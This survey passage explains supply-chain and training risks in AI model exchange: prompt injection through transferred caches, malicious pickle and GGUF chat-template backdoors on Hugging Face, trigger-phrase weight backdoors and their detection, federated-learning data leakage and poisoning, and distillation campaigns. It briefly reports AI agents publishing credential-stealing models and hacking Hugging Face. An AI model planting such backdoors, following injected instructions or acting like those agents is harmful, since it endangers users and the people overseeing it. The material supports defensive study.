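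Better evidence supports another advantage of text, that the receiving model processes it with its own defences. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The model followed 0.4% of these instructions when it read the documents itself, but up to 44.2% when a smaller, undefended model read them and a translator converted that model's cache. It still followed 31.9% with an untranslated cache from its own undefended base model, so translation wasn't the main cause. The defence seems to work mostly while the model is reading, a step it skips when it receives a cache.

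In this example, the smaller model passes on an accurate, unaltered record of a hostile document, so a signature on it would be valid. Baser and colleagues built a guard that corrects incoming caches. With one translator, the guard reduced the rate from 29.6% to 10.0%, mainly by making the model refuse. The researchers say the guard doesn't replace authenticating the source.

The experiments therefore suggest that text is safer when the sender or its documents are untrusted, although none tested whether people notice when an agent lies. Sending a written statement alongside a cache is not a substitute for sending only text, because the statement may not match the cache. An auditor with the model's weights could use the attacks from the previous section to turn much of a cache back into text, but this wouldn't expose the corruption in Brito and Baquero's test, because the altered entries came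 from reasoning steps that produced no text.

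## Downloading a model from a public repository

Unlike a tampered cache, which affects only the tasks that use it, a tampered model can affect everything its new owner does with it. People who run models on their own machines usually get them from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. Each model has its own folder, called a repository. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) counted 3.27 million public repositories in November 2026.

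A downloaded file may run an attacker's code, the model may come from someone other than the expected publisher, or the weights may contain a backdoor. A defence against one of these risks often does not protect against the other two.

### What arrives with the weights

Suppose a developer downloads a chat model with 8 billion parameters. The download contains 16 GB of weights and several small files. A configuration file gives the number of layers and the length of the vectors, so that the software can build the network before filling in the weights. The tokenizer's files contain the vocabulary. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, for example by marking where each turn begins. Some repositories also include Python code for network designs that the standard software doesn't support.

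The small files in a model repository can be as dangerous as the weights. A configuration file can point the loading software to Python code in the same repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that if the user has allowed remote code, this code runs before the software reads any weights. In the case it describes, the security company JFrog caught an AI agent publishing fake models that stole passwords and access keys. The first fake model also ran on the computer where it was made and published the agent's own key. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from real victims.

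### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the most common software for training models, uses it to store weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes the two instructions that matter here. GLOBAL fetches a function from a Python library, and REDUCE calls a function with arguments stored in the file.

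In a legitimate file, these instructions call functions such as the one that arranges stored numbers into a table of weights, but a malicious file can use them to call the function that passes commands to the operating system. The command then runs with all the user's permissions. The file can still produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

The safetensors format has no such instructions. A safetensors file starts with a list of each weight table's name, shape and position, and the rest is numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file. It also rejects a file containing bytes that the list doesn't account for. This doesn't protect against code or a chat template elsewhere in the repository.

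PyTorch now makes pickle safer by default by restricting which functions a file can call. Pradhan and colleagues found a way around the restriction, so safetensors is still the better choice for weights.

### What recent scans found

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between late March and early May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 models they scanned from that site. All 41 used pickle or a format that can contain it. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones.

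These counts overstate the number of criminal attacks. Ali and Case describe only two models in each group as real-world malware, and many of the others look like tests. One of the real ones claimed to be a Qwen2 language model, which would need about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10 kB. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners caught it. (According to Pradhan and colleagues, the site uses three scanners made for models and two general malware scanners.)

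Most model scanners search a file for functions known to be dangerous, without running it. Ali and Case's system, ModelShield, loads the model, gives it made-up input and records the system calls it makes. They compared ModelShield with four other scanners, using their 41 finds and an older test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files.

| Scanner | Detected, of the 41 finds | Detected, of the 84 malicious test files | False alarms, of the 252 harmless files |
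|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score on the 41 finds means little, because ModelShield found them. A fairer comparison used 10,000 models from Hugging Face. The other scanners together flagged 565 of them, but only eight of those were malicious, and ModelShield detected five of the eight.

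ModelShield misses code that does nothing harmful while it monitors the model. In the test set, 23 of its 37 misses were files that only did something harmless, such as printing a message. A more serious attack could evade it by waiting for a certain date or input. A scanner that monitored only loading would miss more, since 19 of the 41 malicious models did nothing harmful until someone used them. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner. Their scanner takes a median of 12 seconds per model, which is slower than the others but fast enough for a large site.

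### Attacks through the chat template

GGUF, a popular format for running models on a personal computer, puts the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template in a single file. Loading a GGUF file doesn't normally run code on the computer, but Düzgün found five malicious ones on Hugging Face, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. He scanned only for attacks on this format, so his results can't show whether GGUF is safer than pickle.

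Two of the files contained a Windows remote-control program, hidden after the last of the weights, in a part of the file that the loading software does not read. The program did nothing until 26 November 2026, when the uploader changed the chat templates. The new templates included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a certain command, and a user who copied and ran that command would start the hidden program. Anyone who had checked the templates before that date would have found nothing wrong.

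In the other three files, the template checked the user's message for a particular phrase. When the phrase appeared, the template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. The chat window didn't show the added text. This works like a backdoor, even if the weights are clean. It isn't limited to GGUF, because safetensors models also come with chat templates.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Ollama, another source of models, was still offering an identical copy of one file, which had 173 downloads there.

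### Look-alike and re-registered names

In May 2026, a fake model reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models. Someone had copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the main difference was an added instruction to run a script.

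The script included fake training code and a function that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. The function's name suggested that it checked the files for tampering. On Windows computers, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker could replace the command at any time without changing the repository. Safetensors would have made no difference, because the victims ran the script themselves.

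The repository appeared to have about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated", since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two automatic patterns. It is therefore unclear how many people ran the script, and popularity is poor evidence that a model is genuine.

An attacker can also take over a name that used to be genuine. Programs identify a model on Hugging Face by its author and title, such as AIOrg/Translator_v1. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. If an organisation had moved its models to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirected requests to the new account, so existing programs kept working. But if someone else then registered the old name and uploaded a model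 under the same title, those programs would download that model instead, without any error message.

The researchers Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names in the model catalogues of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. To demonstrate the risk, they registered one name from each catalogue, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell under each name, and deployed both models. They gained access to the environment that ran each model, although on Vertex AI this was an isolated container with limited permissions. Google now checks daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment.

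Developers can protect themselves by requesting an exact version of a model. Hugging Face stores repositories with Git, a version-control system that computes an identifier for each version from its contents. A program that requests a particular identifier gets an error if someone has replaced the repository. Requesting an exact version also protects against later changes, such as the rewritten chat templates.

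### Planting a backdoor in the weights

A model can come from the expected publisher, in a safe format, and still contain a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple way to plant one. The attacker fine-tunes a small open model, which means training it further on new examples. Most of the examples are questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?", and some of these questions include a wrong suggestion from the user, such as Quito. The model learns to answer "Lima" even when the user suggests Quito.

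In a fraction of the examples, the attacker puts a trigger phrase, "Quartz ledger:", before the question and replaces the correct answer with whatever the user suggested. If the backdoor works, the trained model accepts the user's wrong suggestion nearly 100% of the time when the phrase is present. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of the questions correctly, the same as before.

Ordinary tests won't reveal the backdoor unless they happen to include the phrase. The Llama 3 vocabulary allows about 16 billion possible triggers of just two tokens. A trigger can also be the length of the input, as in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the attack succeeded almost every time when about 5% of the training examples were poisoned.

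Training the model further may not remove a backdoor. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that backdoors can survive safety training. One likely reason is that ordinary training examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. The paper examines backdoored models that leak a user's data through an agent's tools, which could do much more damage than a wrong answer.

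### How well detection works

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can examine how fine-tuning changed the weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) planted a backdoor in Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. The backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to a different server. A script compared each model's weights before and after fine-tuning and listed the tokens that the change affected most. A language model read each one-page list and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, but also wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones.

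The 2.2% false-alarm rate is too high for searching a large repository. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, only about 4% of the flagged models would have one. The method also needs the weights of the original model, and it almost always failed when Bulut removed the rows of the list that showed the backdoor. Bulut couldn't show that the language model did better than a short set of fixed rules applied to the same page. It found more backdoors when it read the results of a low-compute test that ran the model being checked.

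Another approach needs only the ability to send text to the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding a model's answer back to it as the next input, several times in a row. The text gradually drifts towards the examples used in fine-tuning, and may expose the hidden behaviour. In tests on six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, a single starting prompt exposed the backdoor only 19.2% of the time. If prompts succeeded independently of one another, the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts would work is

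$$1-(1-0.192)^n$$

which is 66% for five prompts and 99% for twenty. The real gain is probably smaller, because prompts that all miss the same backdoor aren't independent. The tester also needs some way to recognise malicious output. That is easy for a command that deletes files, but harder for a subtly wrong answer.

A third approach tries many tokens and looks for one that reliably causes bad behaviour. *ToxScreen* (2026) shows that this fails on models that are easy to manipulate anyway, because so many other tokens also work that the real trigger hardly stands out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the typical non-trigger token got past the model's refusals 53% of the time. On a safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of randomly chosen candidates changed the verdict.

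These results cover small or medium-sized models, and mostly backdoors that the researchers planted. A clean test result is therefore some evidence that a model is safe, but much weaker evidence than knowing who trained it and on what data.

### Adapters and compressed versions

Many people publish a small adapter to be used with an existing model, not a complete new model. The most common type, LoRA, leaves the original table of weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables:

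$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the adapter needs only 131,072 numbers for that table, 128 times fewer.

Even a small adapter can carry a backdoor, because it changes how the whole model behaves. Testing the original model without the adapter won't reveal the backdoor. An adapter file can also run code when loaded if it uses pickle. One of the two real malware samples in Ali and Case's first scan posed as a LoRA adapter. When loaded, it collected information about the computer, including settings that often contain passwords, and sent it to outside servers. An adapter is easier to inspect in one way, because it contains only the change to the weights, which Bulut's method otherwise has to calculate.

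Compressed versions store each weight with fewer bits. Using four bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks the developer's model from 16 GB to about 4 GB. Someone other than the developer often makes the compressed version, so the user has to trust a second publisher. Compression also rounds the weights, so a safety test on the original doesn't fully cover the rounded version. A backdoor might survive the rounding, and an attacker who knows the rounding method could in principle design one that appears only in the rounded version.

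Users who compress the original safetensors file themselves don't have to rely on the second publisher. Düzgün also offers a tool that rebuilds a GGUF file without hidden bytes or a malicious template. The tool doesn't change the weights, so any backdoor in them remains.

### What a model signature proves

A publisher can sign a model in much the same way as the sender of a cache can sign that cache.

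1. The publisher computes a hash of every file, including the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and any code.
2. The publisher signs the list of file names and hashes with a private key.
3. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature and computes the hashes again. It stops if any file has changed, is missing or isn't on the list.

A signature shows who published the files, not just which server sent them. If an intruder changed a model on the server, a signature that the developer had made elsewhere would no longer match the files. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026.

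As with caches, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are harmless. The person who uploaded the GGUF files with the hidden program could have signed them too. A signature protects against look-alikes only if the user's software is configured to require the real publisher's signature. Software that wasn't configured to require OpenAI's would have accepted a valid signature from "Open-OSS".

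Publishers also have to keep their private keys safe for years. Sigstore, a system for signing ordinary software, avoids this by linking each signature to an online identity. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) examined five such systems and concluded that they shift usability problems elsewhere rather than solve them.

There seem to be no reliable figures on how many published models are signed. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, has adopted Sigstore, but that is little evidence of how often models are signed. In Saraf and Balassiano's demonstrations, both cloud services deployed re-registered models that a check for the original author's signature would have stopped.

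### Sending models over mobile networks

Phones, cars and base stations may also need to exchange models. *An Overview of the 3GPP Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2023) describes how 3GPP studied this for the radio link in Release 18. The study distinguished three degrees of cooperation between a device and the network.

| Name | What the standard covers |
|---|---|
| x | nothing specific to AI; each side uses its own models |
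| y | signals about models, for example to switch one on or off, but no transfer of models |
| z | the same signals, plus sending models over the radio link |

An ordinary download through a phone app doesn't count as model transfer, because the network handles it like any other data.

One possible use is reporting the state of the radio channel. A model on the phone compresses its measurements, and a matching model at the base station reconstructs them. One company could train both models and send one to the other company. But if the network maker does the training, the phone maker has to reveal confidential details of its design so that the model will run on the phone, and has to trust a model that another company trained. Lin considers it more practical for the companies to train their models separately and share a set of examples. Neither has to hand over a model, but the company receiving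 the examples has to trust them.

Release 18 also set data-rate requirements for model transfer. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper figure of 1.1 Gbit/s for model downloads outside hotspots. At that rate, the developer's 16 GB model would download in about two minutes. Release 19 added requirements for sending models directly between devices, such as cars or robots, including for shared training. But the detailed radio standards are less advanced. *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Release 19 mainly covers models on only one side of the link and leaves models split between phone and base station to later releases.

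Inside an operator's network, the system that calculates a phone's location can fetch a model from the system that trains it. Taksande and colleagues say the network must first check that the location system has permission. This prevents unauthorised downloads, but it doesn't protect the location system if the model is bad.

Model identifiers don't solve this problem either, because the network can't tell from an ID which weights a phone is running. The phone and the network can agree on a model ID, but Lin notes that the ID can stand for a "logical" model, leaving each manufacturer to decide which weights the ID refers to.

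Direct transfer makes it harder to trust a model, because a car might receive it from a stranger's car. A signature from the company that trained the model would let the receiving car check the model's origin without trusting the other car. However, the signature wouldn't reveal a backdoor. If the model processes radio signals, an attacker might be able to activate a backdoor from a distance, as Sagduyu and colleagues did in their simulation.

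## Training together by exchanging model updates

In federated learning, several parties train one model together, each keeping its own data and sharing only model updates. Google introduced the method in 2016 and uses it to train the language models in Gboard, its Android keyboard, on what people type. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also mentions hospitals that train on medical records this way and banks that train fraud detectors.

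### One round of training

1. The server sends the current weights to a group of participants. For one Japanese keyboard model, each group had 6,500 phones, all charging and on Wi-Fi.
2. Each participant $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples and ends up with slightly different weights, $w_k$.
3. It returns those weights, or just the change.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to participants with more data:

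$$w=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples. If a hospital with 1,000 patients computes a value of 0.30 for some weight and one with 3,000 patients computes 0.50, the new value is 0.45. The server then starts the next round. Training the Japanese model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, and 8.5 million phones contributed.

Taksande and colleagues report that 3GPP's Release 19 uses TLS to protect the exchange in one kind of federated learning inside mobile networks. But the server still sees every update, and every participant gets the combined model, so the server or a participant may be able to infer something about another participant's data.

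### How an update reveals an example

Take a single artificial neuron that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds a constant, the bias. Let $e$ be the error, meaning how strongly the loss changes with the neuron's output. For a single training example $x$, the gradients are

$$\text{weight gradient}=e\,x,\qquad \text{bias gradient}=e$$

With the input (3, 5) and an error of 0.2, the participant sends (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2. The server can divide (0.6, 1.0) by 0.2 to recover the input (3, 5). If those numbers were two of a patient's test results, the server would have their exact values.

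Averaging gradients over several examples makes the individual examples harder to recover. Suppose the participant also trains on (1, 2), with an error of −0.1. The average gradients are then (0.25, 0.4) and 0.05, and dividing the first by the second gives (5, 8), which matches neither example.

The blurring is often incomplete, because not every neuron in a layer responds to every example. A common type, called ReLU, contributes no gradient when its output is zero. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, the division still returns that example exactly. The attacker in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) recovers these isolated examples, computes what they contributed to the gradient and subtracts it. This leaves other neurons with only one unknown example, so the attacker can repeat the process.

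The table shows the share of examples that a server recovered by observing one honest update. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and random starting weights.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| Motion-sensor readings | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

A malicious server can recover more examples by choosing the biases so that more neurons each respond to only a few examples. On many of the datasets, this recovered over 90% of the examples in batches of several hundred. The attack recovered unusual images first, so patients with rare diseases could be especially exposed if the same held for their data. However, the attack only works if the network's first layer connects every input to every neuron and the participant sends the gradient of a single training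 step.

### Modern image models leak much less

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the research overstates the danger. They studied the most general attack, which starts from random noise and adjusts it until it would produce the observed gradient. They gave the attacker every advantage, including a batch of one image with a known label.

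The attack largely failed on five modern ImageNet classifiers. Only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise. The attack also failed on three object detectors when they were trained in the normal way. Small design choices could determine whether it worked. It succeeded on a version of the older ResNet-18 that normalises values before each convolution, but not on one that does so afterwards.

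These results don't contradict the table, because the modern classifiers lack the kind of first layer that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack requires. But the results are limited, because Valadi and colleagues tried one target image per setting and excluded attackers who have an image generator trained on similar data. They also warn that small networks for medical images resemble the designs they found vulnerable.

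They also describe the harm that overestimating the risk can do. In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the exchanged weights might reveal patient data, and the project went no further. But the authority's caution looks reasonable, because the pilot used tables of patient data, not images. The motion-sensor readings in the table above are also tabular, and a small network leaked a whole batch of them.

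### Text is easier to recover

A language model's gradient can reveal which tokens were in the training text, a kind of leak that image models don't have. If the model has separate input and output embedding tables, the gradient is non-zero only in the rows of the input table whose tokens occurred in the text. To find the order of the tokens, an attacker can run the model on guessed sentences and compare the resulting gradients with the observed one, much as the collision attack tests guesses against a stolen cache.

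*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reconstructs training text by searching for the combination of candidate sentences whose gradients add up to the observed total. The method was tested on film reviews of up to 512 tokens with GPT-J-6B, an older model with 6 billion parameters. Its reconstructions scored 89 for batches of four reviews and 76 for batches of sixteen, on an overlap scale where 100 means identical text, compared with 58 and 32 for the best earlier method. Text still leaked when participants trained for several passes before sending an update, which is closer to normal practice.

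To send less data, participants may train and share only a small LoRA adapter. This reduces the leak but doesn't remove it. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. When the adapter's tables were four numbers wide, the attack recovered four tokens from each layer's adapter. Wider adapters leaked more, and longer texts were harder to reconstruct.

The attacker may also be another participant. Each participant receives the model before and after a round, so it can calculate the average update $G$. If $c$ participants have equal weight and the attacker's own update is $G_{\text{own}}$, the average of the others is

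$$R=\frac{cG-G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

With only two participants, $R$ is exactly the other participant's update. Averaging therefore doesn't hide either provider's update from the other in a federation as small as the Swedish pilot.

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, attacked larger groups. In one test, the attacker observed the average of the gradients that four participants had each computed from 32 short excerpts of film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 excerpts word for word. Subtracting the gradients of the recovered excerpts exposed others, and after seven more passes the attacker had 100, with no false ones.

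The number of tokens in the average limits the attack. It recovered up to 80% of sentences when there were up to four times as many tokens as numbers in the model's internal vectors, but almost nothing when there were far more tokens. A Gboard round with 6,500 phones and only 16 tokens from each would contain 104,000 tokens, well above the largest test, so the attack would almost certainly fail. A group of only a few hospitals or law firms would be much more exposed. Even then, the full attack works only on models that run two parts of each layer in parallel, and it becomes less reliable with longer texts. When sentences could have up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences it reported as recovered were wrong.

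### How one participant can poison the model

Federated learning also lets every participant change the shared model, so a malicious participant can plant a backdoor like those in downloaded models, without controlling the published file.

The simplest method is for the attacker to send an exaggerated change. With 20 equal participants, the server divides each participant's change by 20, so an attacker who wants to move a weight from 0.50 to 0.80 sends a change of 6.0 instead of 0.3. If the honest changes are small, the new weight ends up close to 0.80. If the attacker does this for every weight, the averaged model becomes roughly the attacker's own. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) describes this attack, called model replacement, for an attacker who takes part in a single round.

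A change of 6.0 is easy to notice among changes of 0.01, so more careful attackers keep their updates at a normal size. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attacker who swaps layers between a clean model and a backdoored one to find which layers matter most to the backdoor, then concentrates the changes in those layers. The attack achieved high success rates without reducing the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

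*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested how many attackers it takes to break seven published defences when 20 participants train a ResNet-18 model to sort small pictures into ten categories. The attackers knew which defence they faced and designed their updates accordingly. One or two were enough to break most of the defences, and four broke the most resistant one. With eight attackers, their backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time, while the model still classified clean pictures well.

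To control one in 20 participants, an attacker would need a single hospital in a federation of 20, but about 425,000 of the phones that trained the Japanese keyboard model. Valadi and colleagues also cite an earlier re-evaluation in which several well-known poisoning attacks did much less damage under realistic conditions. Poisoning therefore seems a more practical threat to small federations, although these usually know who their members are.

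### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B share the number 10, A and C share 3, and B and C share 5:

| Participant | Real update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +10, +3 | 17 |
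| B | 7 | −10, +5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −3, −5 | −7 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server gets the correct total, so masking does not reduce the model's accuracy. If the masks are random over a large enough range, the server can learn nothing about the individual updates from the masked numbers except their total.

Masking requires extra communication and coordination. If C's phone loses its connection before sending, its masks no longer cancel, and the other phones have to help the server remove them. Such interruptions are common. During training of the Japanese model, 6.5 million phones received a task at least once but never finished one.

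Secure aggregation also leaves the sum exposed. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack needs only the average, so it would work just as well with secure aggregation in place. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that an attacker may also learn whether a particular record was in the training data, which is why systems usually combine secure aggregation with differential privacy.

### Differential privacy

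Differential privacy limits how much the result can depend on any one person. In federated learning, each participant first shrinks its update if it exceeds a fixed size, a step called clipping. The system then adds random noise to the sum. Formally, a training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for any two sets of data $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results $S$,

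$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for exceptions. With $\varepsilon=1$, including one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. With $\varepsilon=10$, the limit is about 22,000 times.

Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) announced models trained on user data with an $\varepsilon$ below 1. In a talk with the same title, Xu calls a guarantee of 1 strong and one of 10 reasonable. Calling 10 reasonable is generous judging by the formula alone, but the formula covers the worst possible attacker, and real attacks usually achieve much less. In Shrikanth and colleagues' experiment, every level of noise they tried reduced the number of texts recovered exactly from 100 to zero,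 while clipping without noise made no difference.

Noise makes the model less accurate, and much more so when there are few participants. Daly and colleagues measure the signal as the number of participants per round divided by the amount of noise. One English keyboard model used 6,500 phones and a noise setting of 7.38, for a ratio of about 881. Twenty hospitals with the same setting would have a ratio of 2.7. Differential privacy is therefore practical for a phone keyboard, and Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that every Gboard language model trained on user data now has it. A small group of hospitals needs the protection more, but adding it may make their model much worse.

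### Robust averaging

Robust averaging reduces the influence of unusual updates. The simplest version replaces the average with the median. If five participants send changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 6.0, the average is 1.22 but the median is 0.02. Other methods compare whole updates and discard those that differ too much from the rest.

Filters meant to block malicious updates can also reject honest participants with unusual data. A children's hospital, for example, may send quite different updates from a general hospital. In tests reported in *FedSurrogate* (2026), a defence called FLAME rejected all the malicious participants but also about 32% of the honest ones. FedSurrogate's own method kept the backdoor's success rate below 2.5% when a fifth of the participants were malicious. The resulting model was 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points less accurate than one trained with ordinary averaging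 and no attack.

Filters also assume that the poison comes from a minority whose updates look different. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) tested this with language models. Two filters, Krum and FreqFed, kept the backdoor's success near zero as long as most participants had clean data. They failed when many participants each had a few poisoned examples, because no single update stood out. This could happen without any malicious participant, for example if many companies added the same poisoned public dataset to their own data. (The good result for a clean majority is less reassuring than it looks, since *Hammer and Anvil* found that attackers who design their updates around a defence can often beat it with far fewer participants.)

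### Privacy makes poison harder to find

Secure aggregation conflicts with robust averaging because a server can't take a median or discard an outlier if it receives only the sum. In the masking example, if A had sent an update of 4,000 instead of 4, the server could have detected only that the total was too large.

One compromise is to add up the updates in small groups. With 100 participants in groups of ten, the server can compare ten sums and discard a suspicious one. Discarding a group with one attacker also discards nine honest updates, and each sum hides a participant's update among only nine others. Smaller groups would make the filter more precise but give less privacy.

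Clipping helps with both problems, because it limits the influence of an honest person's data and of an attacker's exaggerated update. If the maximum change is 0.05, the attacker's 6.0 becomes 0.05. Under secure aggregation, the server can't check whether a participant has clipped its update, so it needs some other proof. Clipping also doesn't stop attackers who keep their updates at a normal size. The noise added for differential privacy may drown out a weak backdoor, but it also hides small differences that a filter could use.

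Google's newest system no longer collects updates from phones. Phones instead encrypt their training data and upload it to servers with secure hardware, as Daly and colleagues describe. This hardware hides a running program's memory even from the operator and can prove which program is running. A key service, also running in secure hardware, releases the decryption keys only to programs listed in a public log. Training takes place inside the secure hardware, and only results with added noise are supposed to leave it.

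In the Japanese test, this system used 17.8 million uploads collected in about six days from over twice as many devices as before. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months, and people typed equally well with it. Its privacy loss, measured on a scale called zCDP, was 0.215 instead of 0.641. With $\delta$ at one in ten billion, the standard conversion gives an $\varepsilon$ of at most about 4.7 instead of 8.3.

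Such a system could in principle ease the conflict, because a program inside the secure hardware could check each person's contribution for poison without revealing it to anyone. But users would lose the original promise that training data never leave the phone, and would have to trust the hardware and the published programs instead. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses. So far they have used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the language models that people download. The hardware also can't verify that uploaded text is genuine, so a filter would still have to detect the poison.

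## Copying or stealing a model over the network

Participants in federated learning agree to share a model. Many companies instead keep their weights secret and sell only the model's answers. A competitor can still train its own model on those answers, or break into the company's systems and copy the weights.

### Distillation through the public interface

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when the teacher belongs to another company that forbids it. The student learns to give answers similar to the teacher's, but it doesn't receive the teacher's weights and needn't have the same design.

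Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described such campaigns against it in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). These campaigns typically go as follows.

1. The competitor gets access. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so companies there go through resellers, known as transfer stations, which open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen access keys.
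2. It sends prompts that exercise the skills it wants, such as programming, and saves the answers. It often also tries to obtain the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.
3. It cleans the saved exchanges, sometimes with the teacher's help.
4. It trains the student to reproduce them token by token. Alternatively, the teacher grades the student's own answers, and the student learns from the grades.

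Reasoning traces are valuable because they contain the method as well as the result. The answer "42" to a maths problem gives a student model almost nothing to imitate, while a trace may give it 2,000 tokens of working.

A single request in such a campaign looks like ordinary work. Anthropic gives the example of a request for a data analysis with complete reasoning, which many honest customers also want. The request becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Resellers make this pattern harder to detect by mixing a competitor's requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

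### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy coding agent could reach within days. In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Main targets |
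|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July | reasoning, coding, tool use |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | coding, tool use |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | reasoning, cybersecurity |
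| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | coding sessions |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

An earlier count for Alibaba was much lower. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that it had counted 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges since April. The two counts cover periods that overlap only partly, and Anthropic may have later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

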